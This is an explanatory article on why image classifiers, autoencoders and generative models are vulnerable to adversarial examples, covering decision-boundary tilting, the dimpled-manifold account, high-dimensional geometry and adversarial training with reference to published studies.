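# Adversarial examples in classifiers, autoencoders and generative models

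## What counts as an adversarial example when a model gives no label

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model's output changes far more than it should. In the best-known cases, changes to a photograph's pixels that are too small to see make an image classifier (a model that sorts images into categories) replace a correct label with a wrong one, such as "ostrich". Most research on adversarial examples concerns classifiers, but many neural networks return no label. Some compress an image and rebuild it, and others produce new images. These models are built from much the same components as classifiers, so an explanation of why classifiers fail should imply something about these models too.

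Autoencoders and generative models raise two questions about adversarial examples that are easy to confuse. One is whether a small change to the input can subvert a reconstruction or a generated image, so that a handwritten 3 is reconstructed as a 7, for example. The other is whether a classifier built from a generative model (a model trained to represent the distribution of the data) is harder to fool than an ordinary classifier. The answer to one does not settle the other, because a model could reconstruct images faithfully under attack and still be a poor basis for telling classes apart. Likewise, a generative classifier can give the wrong label however good its images are.

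*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) tested a standard classification layer on top of features from an autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild its input. Making this classifier wrong on every training image took a distortion of 0.086 per pixel (root mean square, with pixels running from 0 to 1), compared with 0.058 and 0.065 for two ordinary networks. A linear classifier with a fairly strong penalty on large weights needed 0.1, so the autoencoder's features were not the only way to gain some resistance. The attacks were all aimed at the labels from an ordinary classification layer, so the experiment did not test a generative classifier or what happened to the autoencoder's reconstructions.

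### The discovery

Adversarial examples appeared in security research and image recognition at about the same time. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues tested whether an attacker could get a malicious PDF past a detector that counts keywords in the file. They allowed only additions, because keywords are easy to add to a PDF but hard to remove. Adding five to ten keywords was enough to get almost any malicious file past a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat surface.

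Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep networks that recognise images, and coined the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried. Random noise does far less damage, because the direction of a change matters much more than its size. When noise made handwritten digits hard for a person to read, a network still classified about half of them correctly, while deliberate changes roughly a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero.

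### Scores, boundaries and distance

A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and returns the class with the highest one. A last step converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. For two classes i and j with logits f_i and f_j, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, define the decision boundary as the set of inputs x where the two scores tie:

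F(x) = f_i(x) − f_j(x) = 0

An adversarial example for a classifier is a point just across such a boundary, so the natural measure of fragility is the distance from an ordinary input to the nearest one. If F is linear, F(x) = w·x + b, the distance is |F(x)| / ‖w‖, the schoolbook formula for the distance from a point to a plane. Neural networks are not linear. Close to x, though, the gradient ∇F(x), which lists how fast F changes as each pixel changes, can stand in for w. That gives the first-order estimate:

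distance ≈ |F(x)| / ‖∇F(x)‖

In words: the lead of the winning class, divided by how steeply that lead can fall.

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose the logit for "cat" is 7 and the logit for "dog" is 3, so that F = 4, and the gradient of F has length 8. The boundary is then about 0.5 away. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers, alters each by about 0.009. That is a little over two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, too small a change for anyone to see.

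*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) turned this estimate into an attack. The algorithm computes the distance to each rival class, steps towards the nearest, recomputes the gradient there and repeats until the label changes. For GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, the average change was about 0.2 percent of the image's length as a vector of pixel values. The algorithm is greedy and may not find the smallest change that works, so the true distances are the same or smaller.

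Lengths here are measured with the Euclidean (L2) norm. The other common measure of perturbation size is the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel. For that norm, the denominator becomes the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

### Finding perturbations and resisting them

Training a network means computing how its loss, a number that is high when the output is wrong, changes with each weight, and then adjusting the weights to lower it. An attacker with access to the network can instead hold the weights fixed, compute how the loss changes with each pixel, and adjust the pixels to raise it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this in a single step, moving every pixel by the same amount ε in whichever direction raised the loss. Setting ε to 0.25, a large change that still leaves black-and-white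 digits readable to people, raised one network's error rate to 89.4 percent. Stronger attacks take many small steps and, after each one, scale back the total change if it exceeds the permitted size.

The obvious response is adversarial training, which generates such inputs during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut the error rate from 89.4 percent to 17.9 percent, but against the same one-step attack they had trained on. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) recount in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that such early robustness was soon found to depend on gradient masking, in which the model's gradients no longer guide the attack to adversarial examples that still exist. Versions that train against many-step attacks have held up better and remain the dominant defence.

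Biggio and colleagues had already encountered masking, though they did not call it that. Their neural networks seemed far harder to evade than their support vector machines because the network's score was nearly flat around many malicious files, which left a gradient-based search with little slope to follow. When they added a term that pulled the search towards typical harmless files, evasion became much easier. According to Wiyatno and colleagues, several defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 failed for a similar reason soon after acceptance. Researchers therefore now expect defences to be tested with an adaptive attack, which is designed for the particular defence and might, for instance, replace a useless gradient with a workable approximation.

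Robust accuracy, the usual summary figure, is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within a stated perturbation size. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point out that any measured value is an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed where the known ones failed. They give the example of a standard network whose accuracy on small photographs falls from 94.78 percent to 0 percent under attack when each pixel value can change by up to 8/255.

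### Learning labels and learning data

An ordinary classifier is a discriminative model, which learns p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an input x. A generative model learns p(x), the probability of an input x, or p(x|y), the probability of x among inputs with label y.

The difference shows up on inputs unlike the training data. A discriminative model trained only on 3s and 7s can give television static a 99 percent probability of being a 3, because its two probabilities must add up to one and it has no output for "neither". A good model of p(x) would give the static a very low probability. Biggio and colleagues likewise noted that the scores of the classifiers they attacked don't account for p(x), so training barely constrains those scores in regions with no data.

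The models in question differ in how much of p(x) they learn.

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses the input to a short latent code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the input from that code. Training minimises the difference between input and output, often measured as squared distance. A plain autoencoder therefore learns what it needs to copy the data and does not output probabilities.

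A variational autoencoder (VAE) does yield one, at least approximately. Its encoder produces a distribution over codes z instead of a single code, and the model defines p(x) as the average of p(x|z) over all codes, weighted by a fixed prior p(z). That average is usually too hard to compute. As Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, set out, training instead raises a lower bound on it:

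E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) ≤ log p(x)

Here q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution, and the expectation is over codes drawn from it. The first term rewards faithful reconstruction. The second measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior and keeps the codes close to the prior, so the decoder can produce plausible new images from codes drawn at random.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, the network learns to predict the noise added to real images at varying strengths. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. If the starting noise is the only input, an attacker has no photograph to tamper with, so attacks on the output are mostly a concern when the model also takes an image to edit or a text to illustrate.

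### Failure without a threshold

An attack on a classifier succeeds if it changes the label, so an attacker can look for the smallest change to the input that does this. Tabacof and colleagues had no such criterion for reconstructions. If a 3 comes back blurred, or with a stray stroke that makes it look somewhat like an 8, it is unclear whether the attack has worked.

Some of the abruptness in the classifier's case comes from how its output is reported. In the cat example, F starts at 4. If cat and dog were the only classes and the slope stayed constant, moving towards the boundary in steps of 0.25 would lower F steadily from 4 to 2, 0 and −2. The probability of "cat" would fall from 98 to 88, 50 and 12 percent, and the label would flip once, as F crossed zero. Tabacof and colleagues found this pattern in real classifiers, where the logits changed roughly in proportion to the distortion but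 the probabilities changed abruptly. Comparing a flipped label with a gradually worsening picture is therefore partly a comparison of two ways of measuring the output.

For reconstruction, a rough test is to compare the change in the output with the change in the input. A perfect copier would change its output by exactly as much as its input changed, so an output that changes ten or fifty times as much has changed too much. The cut-off is still a matter of judgement. If the attacker alters the 3 so heavily that it looks like a 7, an autoencoder that returns a 7 has reconstructed its input correctly. Any claim that an autoencoder was fooled therefore needs to give the sizes of both the input change and the output change.

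What counts as an adversarial example also depends on the attacker's goal. The easiest goal is to spoil the output, in which case any sufficiently bad reconstruction counts. It is harder to make the model return a target image chosen in advance. Tabacof and colleagues tried this and found that targeting the output pixels only blurred the result, so they targeted the latent code instead. Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial examples for generative models*, attacked VAEs and a related design through the latent code, the training loss and an attached classifier.

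The remaining goal is to make the model assign a misleading likelihood, either a high p(x) to an input unlike the data or a low p(x) to a typical one. This matters when p(x) is used to screen out unusual inputs. It matters even more for a generative classifier, which picks the class under which the input is most probable, because an attacker who can change which class that is can cause a misclassification. A VAE whose reconstructions resist every attempt to steer them might still have likelihoods that are easy to manipulate, and tests of its reconstructions would not reveal this.

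### Four explanations and what they predict

Salvatore and colleagues review the competing theories of why classifiers are fragile, report no consensus, and add their own. The four explanations that matter most here have different implications for autoencoders, which is why autoencoders are worth attacking.

- Under-determined boundary: training a model only to separate classes leaves its scores almost free wherever there are no data, so a short step off the data can cross a boundary. A model that has to account for the whole input should be much harder to subvert.
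- High dimension: a network sums over thousands of inputs, so thousands of tiny changes that all push the same way, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued, add up to a large one. An encoder sums over the same pixels, and an autoencoder should be fragile too.
- Fragile but predictive patterns: classifiers rely on non-robust features, patterns that really do predict the label but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. An autoencoder has no label to predict and gains little from copying such faint patterns, so it should largely escape.
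- Superposition: in the account that gives *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) its title, networks represent more features than they have dimensions, the features' directions overlap, and a perturbation can exploit the overlap. An autoencoder that squeezes many features into a short code should be vulnerable as well, and more so the tighter the squeeze.

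## The view that fragility comes from training only a boundary

A classification loss depends only on a network's scores at the training inputs, so it does not constrain the decision boundary away from the data. This leaves much of the boundary unconstrained, because natural images occupy only a thin, low-dimensional region of the space of possible images, called the data manifold. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, estimated the number of independent directions in which an image can vary slightly without leaving the manifold. Three methods gave estimates between 13 and 38 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and between 9 and 32 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each. In every other direction, the boundary is "merely an extrapolation".

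If that freedom causes adversarial examples, a model of how the images themselves are distributed should escape them.

### A boundary that can tilt for free

Two dimensions are enough to show the effect. Suppose one class has its mean at (1, 0) and the other at (−1, 0), and the data vary a little along the first axis and not at all along the second. Take a classifier with the score

F(x) = x1 + k·x2

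that picks the class on the right when F is positive. Every data point has x2 = 0, so its score is x1 whatever the value of k. Accuracy is therefore the same for every k, and so is the loss. The distance from a class mean to the boundary, however, is

1 / √(1 + k²)

which is 1 at k = 0 and about 0.1 at k = 10. With k = 10, the boundary point nearest to (1, 0) is about (0.99, −0.10), so almost the whole step runs along an axis that has nothing to do with the class.

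Now model each class's distribution instead. Give each class a normal distribution around its mean, with the same variances s1² and s2² for both classes and no correlation between the axes. (The data do not vary along the second axis, so s2 has to be set to some small positive number.) The difference between the two log-probabilities is

log p(x|right) − log p(x|left) = [(x1 + 1)² − (x1 − 1)²] / (2·s1²) = 2·x1 / s1²

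The terms in x2 are the same for both classes, so they cancel. The boundary is back at x1 = 0, at distance 1 from each mean, with no free parameter k.

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019) make the same argument for images in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* The probability of an input under a class is closely related to the input's distance from that class's manifold. If adversarial examples lie off the manifold, a generative classifier should therefore resist many of them.

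The example shows that a tilted boundary can classify these data just as well, but not that training will produce one. A linear support vector machine penalises large weights, so training it on these data would give k = 0, because any weight on x2 adds to the penalty without improving any score. The view still doesn't explain why real classifiers end up with something like a large k.

### Overfitting along thin directions

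Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, offer an explanation for the fragility of linear classifiers. They compare each classifier with the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an input to the class whose mean is closer. They measure the strength of a classifier's adversarial examples by reflecting the mean of one class through the boundary. The adversarial examples are weakest when the reflection lands on the other class's mean. If the reflection barely moves the mean, a tiny perturbation is enough to change the label. When the boundary passes midway between the means, this measure equals the angle between the boundary and the nearest-centroid boundary. For the classifier with k = 10, that angle is 84 degrees out of a possible 90.

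Real data vary at least a little in most directions, so tilting the boundary usually changes the labels of some points. Tanay and Griffin calculate how many for normally distributed data whose variance is 1 along one axis and one millionth along the other. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees along the low-variance axis changes the label of only 0.2 percent of the points.

A classifier's boundary can therefore tilt a long way to fit a few difficult training examples, with almost no effect on how it classifies the rest. Tanay and Griffin observed this in support vector machines. When the penalty on large weights was weak, the boundary tilted along low-variance directions and overfitted the training data, and the adversarial examples were strong. The classifier approached the nearest-centroid classifier when the penalty was very strong.

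They do not attribute every tilt to overfitting. When a low-variance direction really helps separate the classes, even the most accurate linear classifier has a large angle and strong adversarial examples. A heavier penalty would make such a classifier more robust but less accurate.

### The dimpled manifold

Deep networks have curved boundaries. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes an account of what happens to such a boundary during training. In a simple illustration, the data lie on a flat horizontal sheet halfway up a cube, with red and blue patches arranged like a chessboard. When Shamir and colleagues trained a network on data like these, the boundary lay almost flat along the sheet, passing just below the red patches and just above the blue ones, rather than forming the vertical walls one might expect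 between the colours.

The dimpled manifold model divides training into a fast clinging phase, in which the decision boundary moves close to the data manifold, and a slower dimpling phase, in which the boundary develops shallow bulges that put each training example on the correct side. The boundary is like a thin sheet of metal under a hammer, with red examples belonging above it and blue ones below. Training knocks the sheet down at red patches where it starts above the data, and up at blue patches where it starts below. Training leaves the sheet alone where examples are already on the correct side, so nearly all the blows push it towards the data. If the classifier's score also changes steeply in the vertical direction, a shallow dimple is enough for a confident answer.

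In this account, an adversarial perturbation is a short vertical step through the boundary. That would explain why perturbations are so small, and why they look like noise rather than the target class, since the images of that class are far away horizontally.

Shamir and colleagues tested the account on real images by training autoencoders to approximate the manifold, then comparing unrestricted attacks with attacks confined to directions along it. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The autoencoders for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet covered only two classes each.

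| Dataset | Directions along the manifold | Distance needed along the manifold, relative to an unrestricted attack | The same ratio if sensitivity were even in all directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

Attacks confined to the perpendicular directions needed only 1 to 3 percent more distance than unrestricted ones. This supports the dimpled picture less strongly than it first appears to, as the last column shows. If r of the n directions run along the manifold and a network is equally sensitive to all n, an attack confined to those r has to go about √(n/r) times as far as an unrestricted one. Attacks along the manifold had to go farther than that only on the CIFAR-10 network.

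So the measurements are poor evidence that training adds sensitivity off the manifold, but they do show that training fails to remove it. Changes perpendicular to the manifold have no bearing on the label, yet the networks responded to them about as strongly, per direction, as to meaningful changes. There are so many perpendicular directions that together they account for most of the networks' sensitivity.

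### Weights that training never touches

Some of that sensitivity may simply be left over from before training. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove this for networks of the form

N(x) = Σ u_i · max(0, w_i·x)

Here w_i is the vector of incoming weights of hidden unit i, u_i is its outgoing weight, and ReLU is the function max(0, ·). The weights start at small random values, and training adjusts only the w_i. All the training inputs lie in a flat subspace of the input space.

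The gradient of the loss with respect to w_i is a weighted sum of training inputs. A sum of vectors in the subspace is also in the subspace, so gradient descent never changes the part of w_i perpendicular to it. This part doesn't affect the network's output on the data, because its dot product with every data point is zero. But when an attacker adds a perpendicular change to an input, the trained network responds to that change with its original random weights.

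Melamed and colleagues calculate how strong the response is. With high probability, the gradient of N at any point in the subspace has a perpendicular part of length at least

√(a·b / 2)

where a is the share of hidden units active at that point and b is the share of input directions perpendicular to the data. If half the units are active and nine-tenths of the directions are unused, this comes to 0.47, however many pixels there are. By the first-order estimate, a score of 4 is then at most about 8 away from zero. An input whose entries are all about 1 in size has length 28 if there are 784 of them and 388 if there are 150,528, so the perturbation becomes relatively smaller as the input grows.

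A steep gradient at one point doesn't guarantee that the label flips, so a further theorem constructs the perturbation explicitly. This perturbation lies along the same line for every input, and only its length and sign vary. The proof requires far more unused directions than hidden units, which Melamed and colleagues describe as a limitation of their technique.

If this mechanism is right, shrinking the starting weights should move the boundary farther from the data in the perpendicular directions but not in the others. Melamed and colleagues tested this with three-layer networks, on points from a 28-dimensional sphere and on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. Smaller starting weights made the networks harder to fool with perpendicular and unrestricted attacks, and had almost no effect on attacks within the data subspace. A penalty on large weights works similarly, because at every step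 it slightly shrinks the weights that training would otherwise leave unchanged. These results are better evidence than the attack distances in the table, because they come from changing the supposed cause.

Real images fit the assumptions only roughly. For CIFAR-10, 216 directions account for 95 percent of the variance, but the remaining 5 percent is spread over the other directions, so training also adjusts the weights along them. It is an open problem whether the result extends to curved manifolds.

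Haldar and colleagues object that leftover weights matter only because training stops early. If training continued to convergence, the trained weights would keep growing until the leftover part was negligible by comparison. They attribute fragility instead to weights learned in training. In their model, each class consists of clusters, each displaced by a small random offset in the full input space. Within the training data, the offset identifies the cluster, and therefore the label, so training builds up weights along it. They prove that the perturbation needed to change the label shrinks as the gap between the number of input dimensions and the number of data dimensions grows.

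This matters for generative models, because an offset that goes with the class can tilt their boundaries too. In the two-dimensional example, move the means very slightly, to (1, 0.001) and (−1, −0.001), and let the standard deviations be 0.3 along the first axis and 0.003 along the second. A generative classifier weights each difference between the means by one over the variance, which gives

k = 0.001 × (0.3 / 0.003)² = 10

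The boundary is again only 0.1 from each mean, although the model describes the data correctly. The generative model's remaining advantage is that it can be used to reject inputs with very low p(x). The nearest boundary point is about 33 standard deviations from the class mean along the thin axis, so a check on p(x) would reject an input there, whereas choosing the more probable class offers no protection by itself.

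### Encoders and denoisers

Nothing in the argument about untouched weights depends on labels. Let W be the weight matrix of a fully connected first layer, in which every unit receives every pixel. For any loss L, the gradient is

∂L/∂W = Σ_j δ_j·x_jᵀ

where x_j is the j-th training input and δ_j describes how the loss changes with the layer's outputs for that input. Replacing a classification loss with a reconstruction loss changes the δ_j and nothing else. If a direction v is perpendicular to every training input, then x_jᵀv = 0 for all j, and plain gradient descent leaves Wv at its starting value. An encoder trained to reconstruct clean images therefore has exactly the same untrained directions as a classifier trained on those images.

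The two-dimensional example also applies to autoencoders. Suppose an encoder computes the code z = x1 + k·x2 and the decoder returns (z, 0). This autoencoder reconstructs every data point perfectly for any k. But with k = 10, it maps the input (1, −0.2) to (−1, 0), the mean of the other class. A change of 0.2 in the input changes the output by 2, even though the model has no decision boundary.

A VAE trained on clean images has the same gap, because it adds randomness to the code, after the encoder has processed the input. *A manifold learning perspective on representation learning* (2021) warns more generally that an encoder trained on data near a manifold is likely to give arbitrary results for outliers, and the reconstruction then lands far from the nearest point on the manifold.

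Unlike a plain autoencoder, a denoising autoencoder receives an image with random noise added and learns to return the clean original. In the example, adding noise of standard deviation σ to both coordinates adds a term k²σ² to the average squared error. With σ = 0.1 and k = 10, that term equals 1, which is as much error as returning (0, 0) for every clean input. Training on noisy inputs therefore drives k to zero, whereas training on clean inputs does not constrain it.

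The same thing happens in high dimensions. *Representation Learning* (2012) explains that random noise there is almost perpendicular to the manifold. Training with noise therefore mostly teaches the model about directions that clean data don't cover. According to *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution* (2012), a model trained this way can become nearly insensitive to perpendicular changes but stay sensitive to changes along the manifold, because it needs those to tell neighbouring images apart.

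*Fortified Networks* (2018) points out that the learned correction may fail far from the manifold, where training rarely samples points, although larger noise extends the region in which it works. Training with random noise also penalises average sensitivity over all directions, but an attacker needs only the direction in which the model is most sensitive.

Classifiers can benefit from training on perturbed inputs too. Shamir and colleagues expect training on random noise to deepen the dimples in a classifier's boundary, much as adversarial training does. In the two-dimensional example, adversarial training that requires the correct label everywhere within 0.5 of each mean rules out every k above 1.7. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt along low-variance directions in deep networks. Consistent with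 this, Paiton and colleagues found that the training method had a much stronger effect on boundary distance than architecture or test accuracy.

The boundary view therefore groups models as much by their training inputs as by whether they have a boundary. Under this view, an autoencoder trained on clean images belongs with an ordinary classifier, and a diffusion model, which is trained on many levels of noise, belongs with a classifier trained on perturbed images.

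The argument about untrained directions is exact only for networks with a fully connected first layer trained by plain gradient descent. Most image networks begin with a convolutional layer, which applies the same small set of weights to every patch of the image. A patch of three by three colour pixels has 27 numbers, and a few thousand photographs contain patches that vary in all 27 directions. Common training methods that rescale each weight's update separately also move weights outside the span of the inputs. In either case, the argument supports only the weaker claim that clean data constrain some directions far less than others.

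### Adversarial examples on the manifold

This view assumes that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, but some lie on it. For instance, networks trained to tell concentric spheres apart misclassify points on the spheres themselves. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) looked for such examples in images. One of their datasets consists of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by known amounts, so the manifold is known exactly. For handwritten characters, clothing and faces, they approximated the manifold with generative models trained separately for each class.

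They then perturbed the latent code instead of the pixels, so that every candidate was an image the decoder could produce for the original class. The classifiers mislabeled some of these images, but such errors were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. The changes also made visual sense, such as removing the tail of an 8.

If adversarial examples exist on the manifold, the classifier's freedom off the manifold cannot be the whole explanation for its fragility. Stutz and colleagues reply that these examples are ordinary generalisation errors, which are mistakes on unusual but genuine members of a class. They trained classifiers on 250 to 40,000 images. With more training images, test error fell and attacks along the manifold succeeded less often, but ordinary pixel attacks succeeded about as often as before unless the classifier was trained adversarially.

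We would expect this difference from the tilted-boundary example. More data points with x2 = 0 improve the estimate of where to divide the first axis, but they don't constrain k. The pixel attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is so much that success rates might not have been able to fall far. However, the average size of the perturbation on the face photographs supported the same conclusion.

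Stutz and colleagues also report that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold almost at a right angle, but this adds little because a random perturbation would too. The letter images have 784 pixels and, for a given letter and typeface, only six ways to vary, so a random perturbation would have less than a tenth of its length along the manifold.

Generative models can also make errors on the manifold. A model fitted to a few hundred images would misclassify unusual members of a class, and a check on p(x) would not reliably catch the mistake, since the images are genuine.

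## The view that high dimension makes any network fragile

Errors on the manifold are less puzzling if a network's fragility comes from its number of inputs as well as from directions that training leaves unconstrained. Someone who can change 150,528 pixel values slightly can greatly change any quantity that adds them up. Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument in 2014. They argued that deep networks are fragile because they are too linear, while others at the time suspected that the cause was extreme nonlinearity.

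### Small changes that add up

Take a score that is a weighted sum of the pixel values, w·x. A perturbation η shifts it by w·η. If no value may change by more than ε, the attacker does best by moving every value by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The score then shifts by

ε · (|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_n|) = ε·m·n

where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average size of a weight. The limit on each value stays the same as the image grows, but the shift in the score grows in proportion to n.

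A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the weights average 0.01 in size and the attacker moves each value by one brightness step, 1/255, the score shifts by

150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 5.9

That is more than enough to overcome the lead of 4 that "cat" had over "dog" in the earlier example. If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the contributions cancel. For weights of equal size, the typical shift is √150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 0.015, or 388 times smaller.

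This gap also limits what a network can learn from random noise. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on images with each pixel randomly raised or lowered by 0.25. Their one-step attack of the same size still produced an error rate of 86.2 percent, compared with 89.4 percent after ordinary training. In the two-dimensional example of the previous section, noise removed the tilt because it often pointed roughly along the sensitive direction. In 784 dimensions it almost never does, so there is less reason to expect that a model trained to remove noise will also resist deliberate changes.

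High dimension alone does not make a network fragile, though, because genuine evidence for a class also adds up across pixels. If we replace every pixel with four copies, each with the original weight, the attack shifts the score four times as far, but the lead it must overcome is also four times as large. The attack works only if it removes more per input value, on average, than the lead provides. A lead of 4 spread over 150,528 values is about 0.000027 per value, and the attack removes 0.000039.

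### How linear a deep network is

The calculation is exact for a linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell 3s from 7s, and their attack raised its error rate from 1.6 to 99 percent. A deep network with ReLU units is only piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into many small pieces and the output is a different linear function on each.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, a 2019 paper, tested the assumption by counting the linear pieces along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version. The line crossed many pieces, and attack directions tended to cross more than random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. The count does rule out exact linearity over the length of an attack, but it doesn't measure whether the slopes on neighbouring pieces are similar, which is all the sum above requires.

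Other evidence suggests that the slopes are similar but not equal. A single step along the gradient fools most networks, which would be surprising if the slope changed completely along the way. Attacks that take many steps work even better, and Salvatore and colleagues take this as evidence against the linear account.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested two simpler models on adversarial examples made for a deep network. When a linear classifier and the deep network were both wrong, the two models chose the same wrong digit 84.6 percent of the time. The figure was 54.3 percent for a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only to inputs near a stored template. A good part of the deep network's behaviour under attack therefore looks linear. When the researchers attacked the radial basis function network directly, it misclassified 55.4 percent of the digits, but its average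 confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2 percent.

The sum doesn't depend on labels or a decision boundary. If w holds the weights leading to one coordinate of an autoencoder's latent code, the same perturbation moves that coordinate by 5.9. A VAE's prior usually gives each coordinate a standard deviation of 1, so a shift of that size would move the coordinate from one end of its normal range to the other.

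### Two concentric spheres

A second argument from high dimension does not assume linearity. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, set up a classification problem simple enough to analyse exactly. The task is to tell which of two spheres in 500 dimensions a point lies on, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. Half the points are drawn at random from each sphere. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones.

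They then searched deliberately for mistakes by moving a point in small steps that raised the loss. After each step, they returned the point to its original distance from the centre, so its correct label never changed. When the search began at random points on the inner sphere, it found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no mistakes.

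Gilmer and colleagues prove that some such result is unavoidable for any model that makes errors. If a model classifies a share p of the inner sphere correctly, with p at least one half and below 1, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of the order of

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

Here n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, with Φ⁻¹(p) = 2.33 for p = 0.99. If the error rate stays constant, the distance to the nearest error therefore shrinks like 1/√n.

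The proof starts from a known theorem that, of all the ways to arrange errors over a given share of the sphere, a cap keeps them farthest from other points on average. A cap is the set of all points beyond some height along one axis. The proof then uses concentration of measure, the fact that almost all points on a high-dimensional sphere lie close to the equator, whichever axis we choose. The squares of the n coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically about 1/√n in size. To cover 1 percent of the sphere, a cap must reach down to a height of about 2.33/√n, which is 0.10 in 500 dimensions. A point on the equator is then about 0.10 from an error. In three dimensions, a cap covering the same share starts at height 0.98, and a point on the equator is 1.27 away.

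Higher accuracy increases the distance only slightly. Even at an error rate of one in ten million, the formula gives a distance of 0.23. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on training sets of different sizes. Wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance was close to the maximum the theorem allows.

However, the theorem assumes that the classifier makes some errors. A classifier that compares a point's length with 1.15 makes none, in any number of dimensions. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) builds a robust classifier for these spheres from the distances between points. So high dimension does not rule out a robust solution, but it makes it easy for training to reach a tiny error rate without finding one.

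Gilmer and colleagues demonstrated this with a network whose boundary is always an ellipsoid,

α_1·z_1² + α_2·z_2² + … + α_500·z_500² = 1

where z is a rotated copy of the input. The network is free of errors only if every coefficient lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. Given unlimited data, training found such coefficients. Given a million examples, it left most of them outside the range, yet the network made no mistakes on 20 million test points. At a typical point, the coefficients that are too large and those that are too small average out. An attacker can move to a point where they don't.

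More training did not always help. When Gilmer and colleagues started training the network from correct coefficients, the average loss kept falling, but the worst-case loss rose, and within 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples again.

### The shape of the error region

Natural images vary far more in some directions than in others, unlike points spread evenly over a sphere. The distance to the nearest error therefore depends on which direction the errors lie in, as well as on how many there are.

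Gilmer and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical error regions for MNIST, each containing every point in image space on one side of a flat boundary. The first boundary cuts across one of the directions in which the digits vary most.

| Error region | Share of digits in it | Average distance to it |
|---|---|---|
| Cut across a direction of high variation | 1 percent | 6.59 |
| Cut across a direction of low variation | 0.01 percent | 0.084 |
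| Errors of a trained convolutional network | 0.7 percent | 1.3 |

The second region holds a hundredth as many digits as the first but is almost eighty times closer. The trained network's errors are about five times closer than that error rate requires, so the error rate alone does not explain the network's fragility. A boundary tilted along a low-variance direction would produce a nearby region with few digits in it.

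Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, work out which data permit a robust classifier. They use "concentration" in a different sense from concentration of measure: for them, data are concentrated if nearly all of them lie in a tiny share of the space's volume. Suppose a classifier withstands every change of length up to ε on all but a share δ of the data. Then, they prove, for at least one class a share of at least 1 − δ of its data lies in a region of volume no more than

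C · e^(−nε)

where C is the volume of everything the classifier assigns to that class. The inputs that keep their label under every such change form the class's region with a layer of thickness ε shaved off. In high dimensions, that layer is almost the whole region. If we shave a layer of 0.01 off a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, about four parts in 100 trillion of its volume remain.

Robustness therefore requires concentrated data, and concentration is also sufficient if the classes are far enough apart. For example, Pal and colleagues place one class within 0.1 of a pole of a high-dimensional sphere and spread the other evenly over the rest. A hyperplane separates the two robustly, because concentration of measure leaves almost none of the second class near the pole. An earlier theorem about unavoidable adversarial examples on the sphere does not rule this out, because its bound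 depends on the highest density of a class, and that density is unbounded near the pole.

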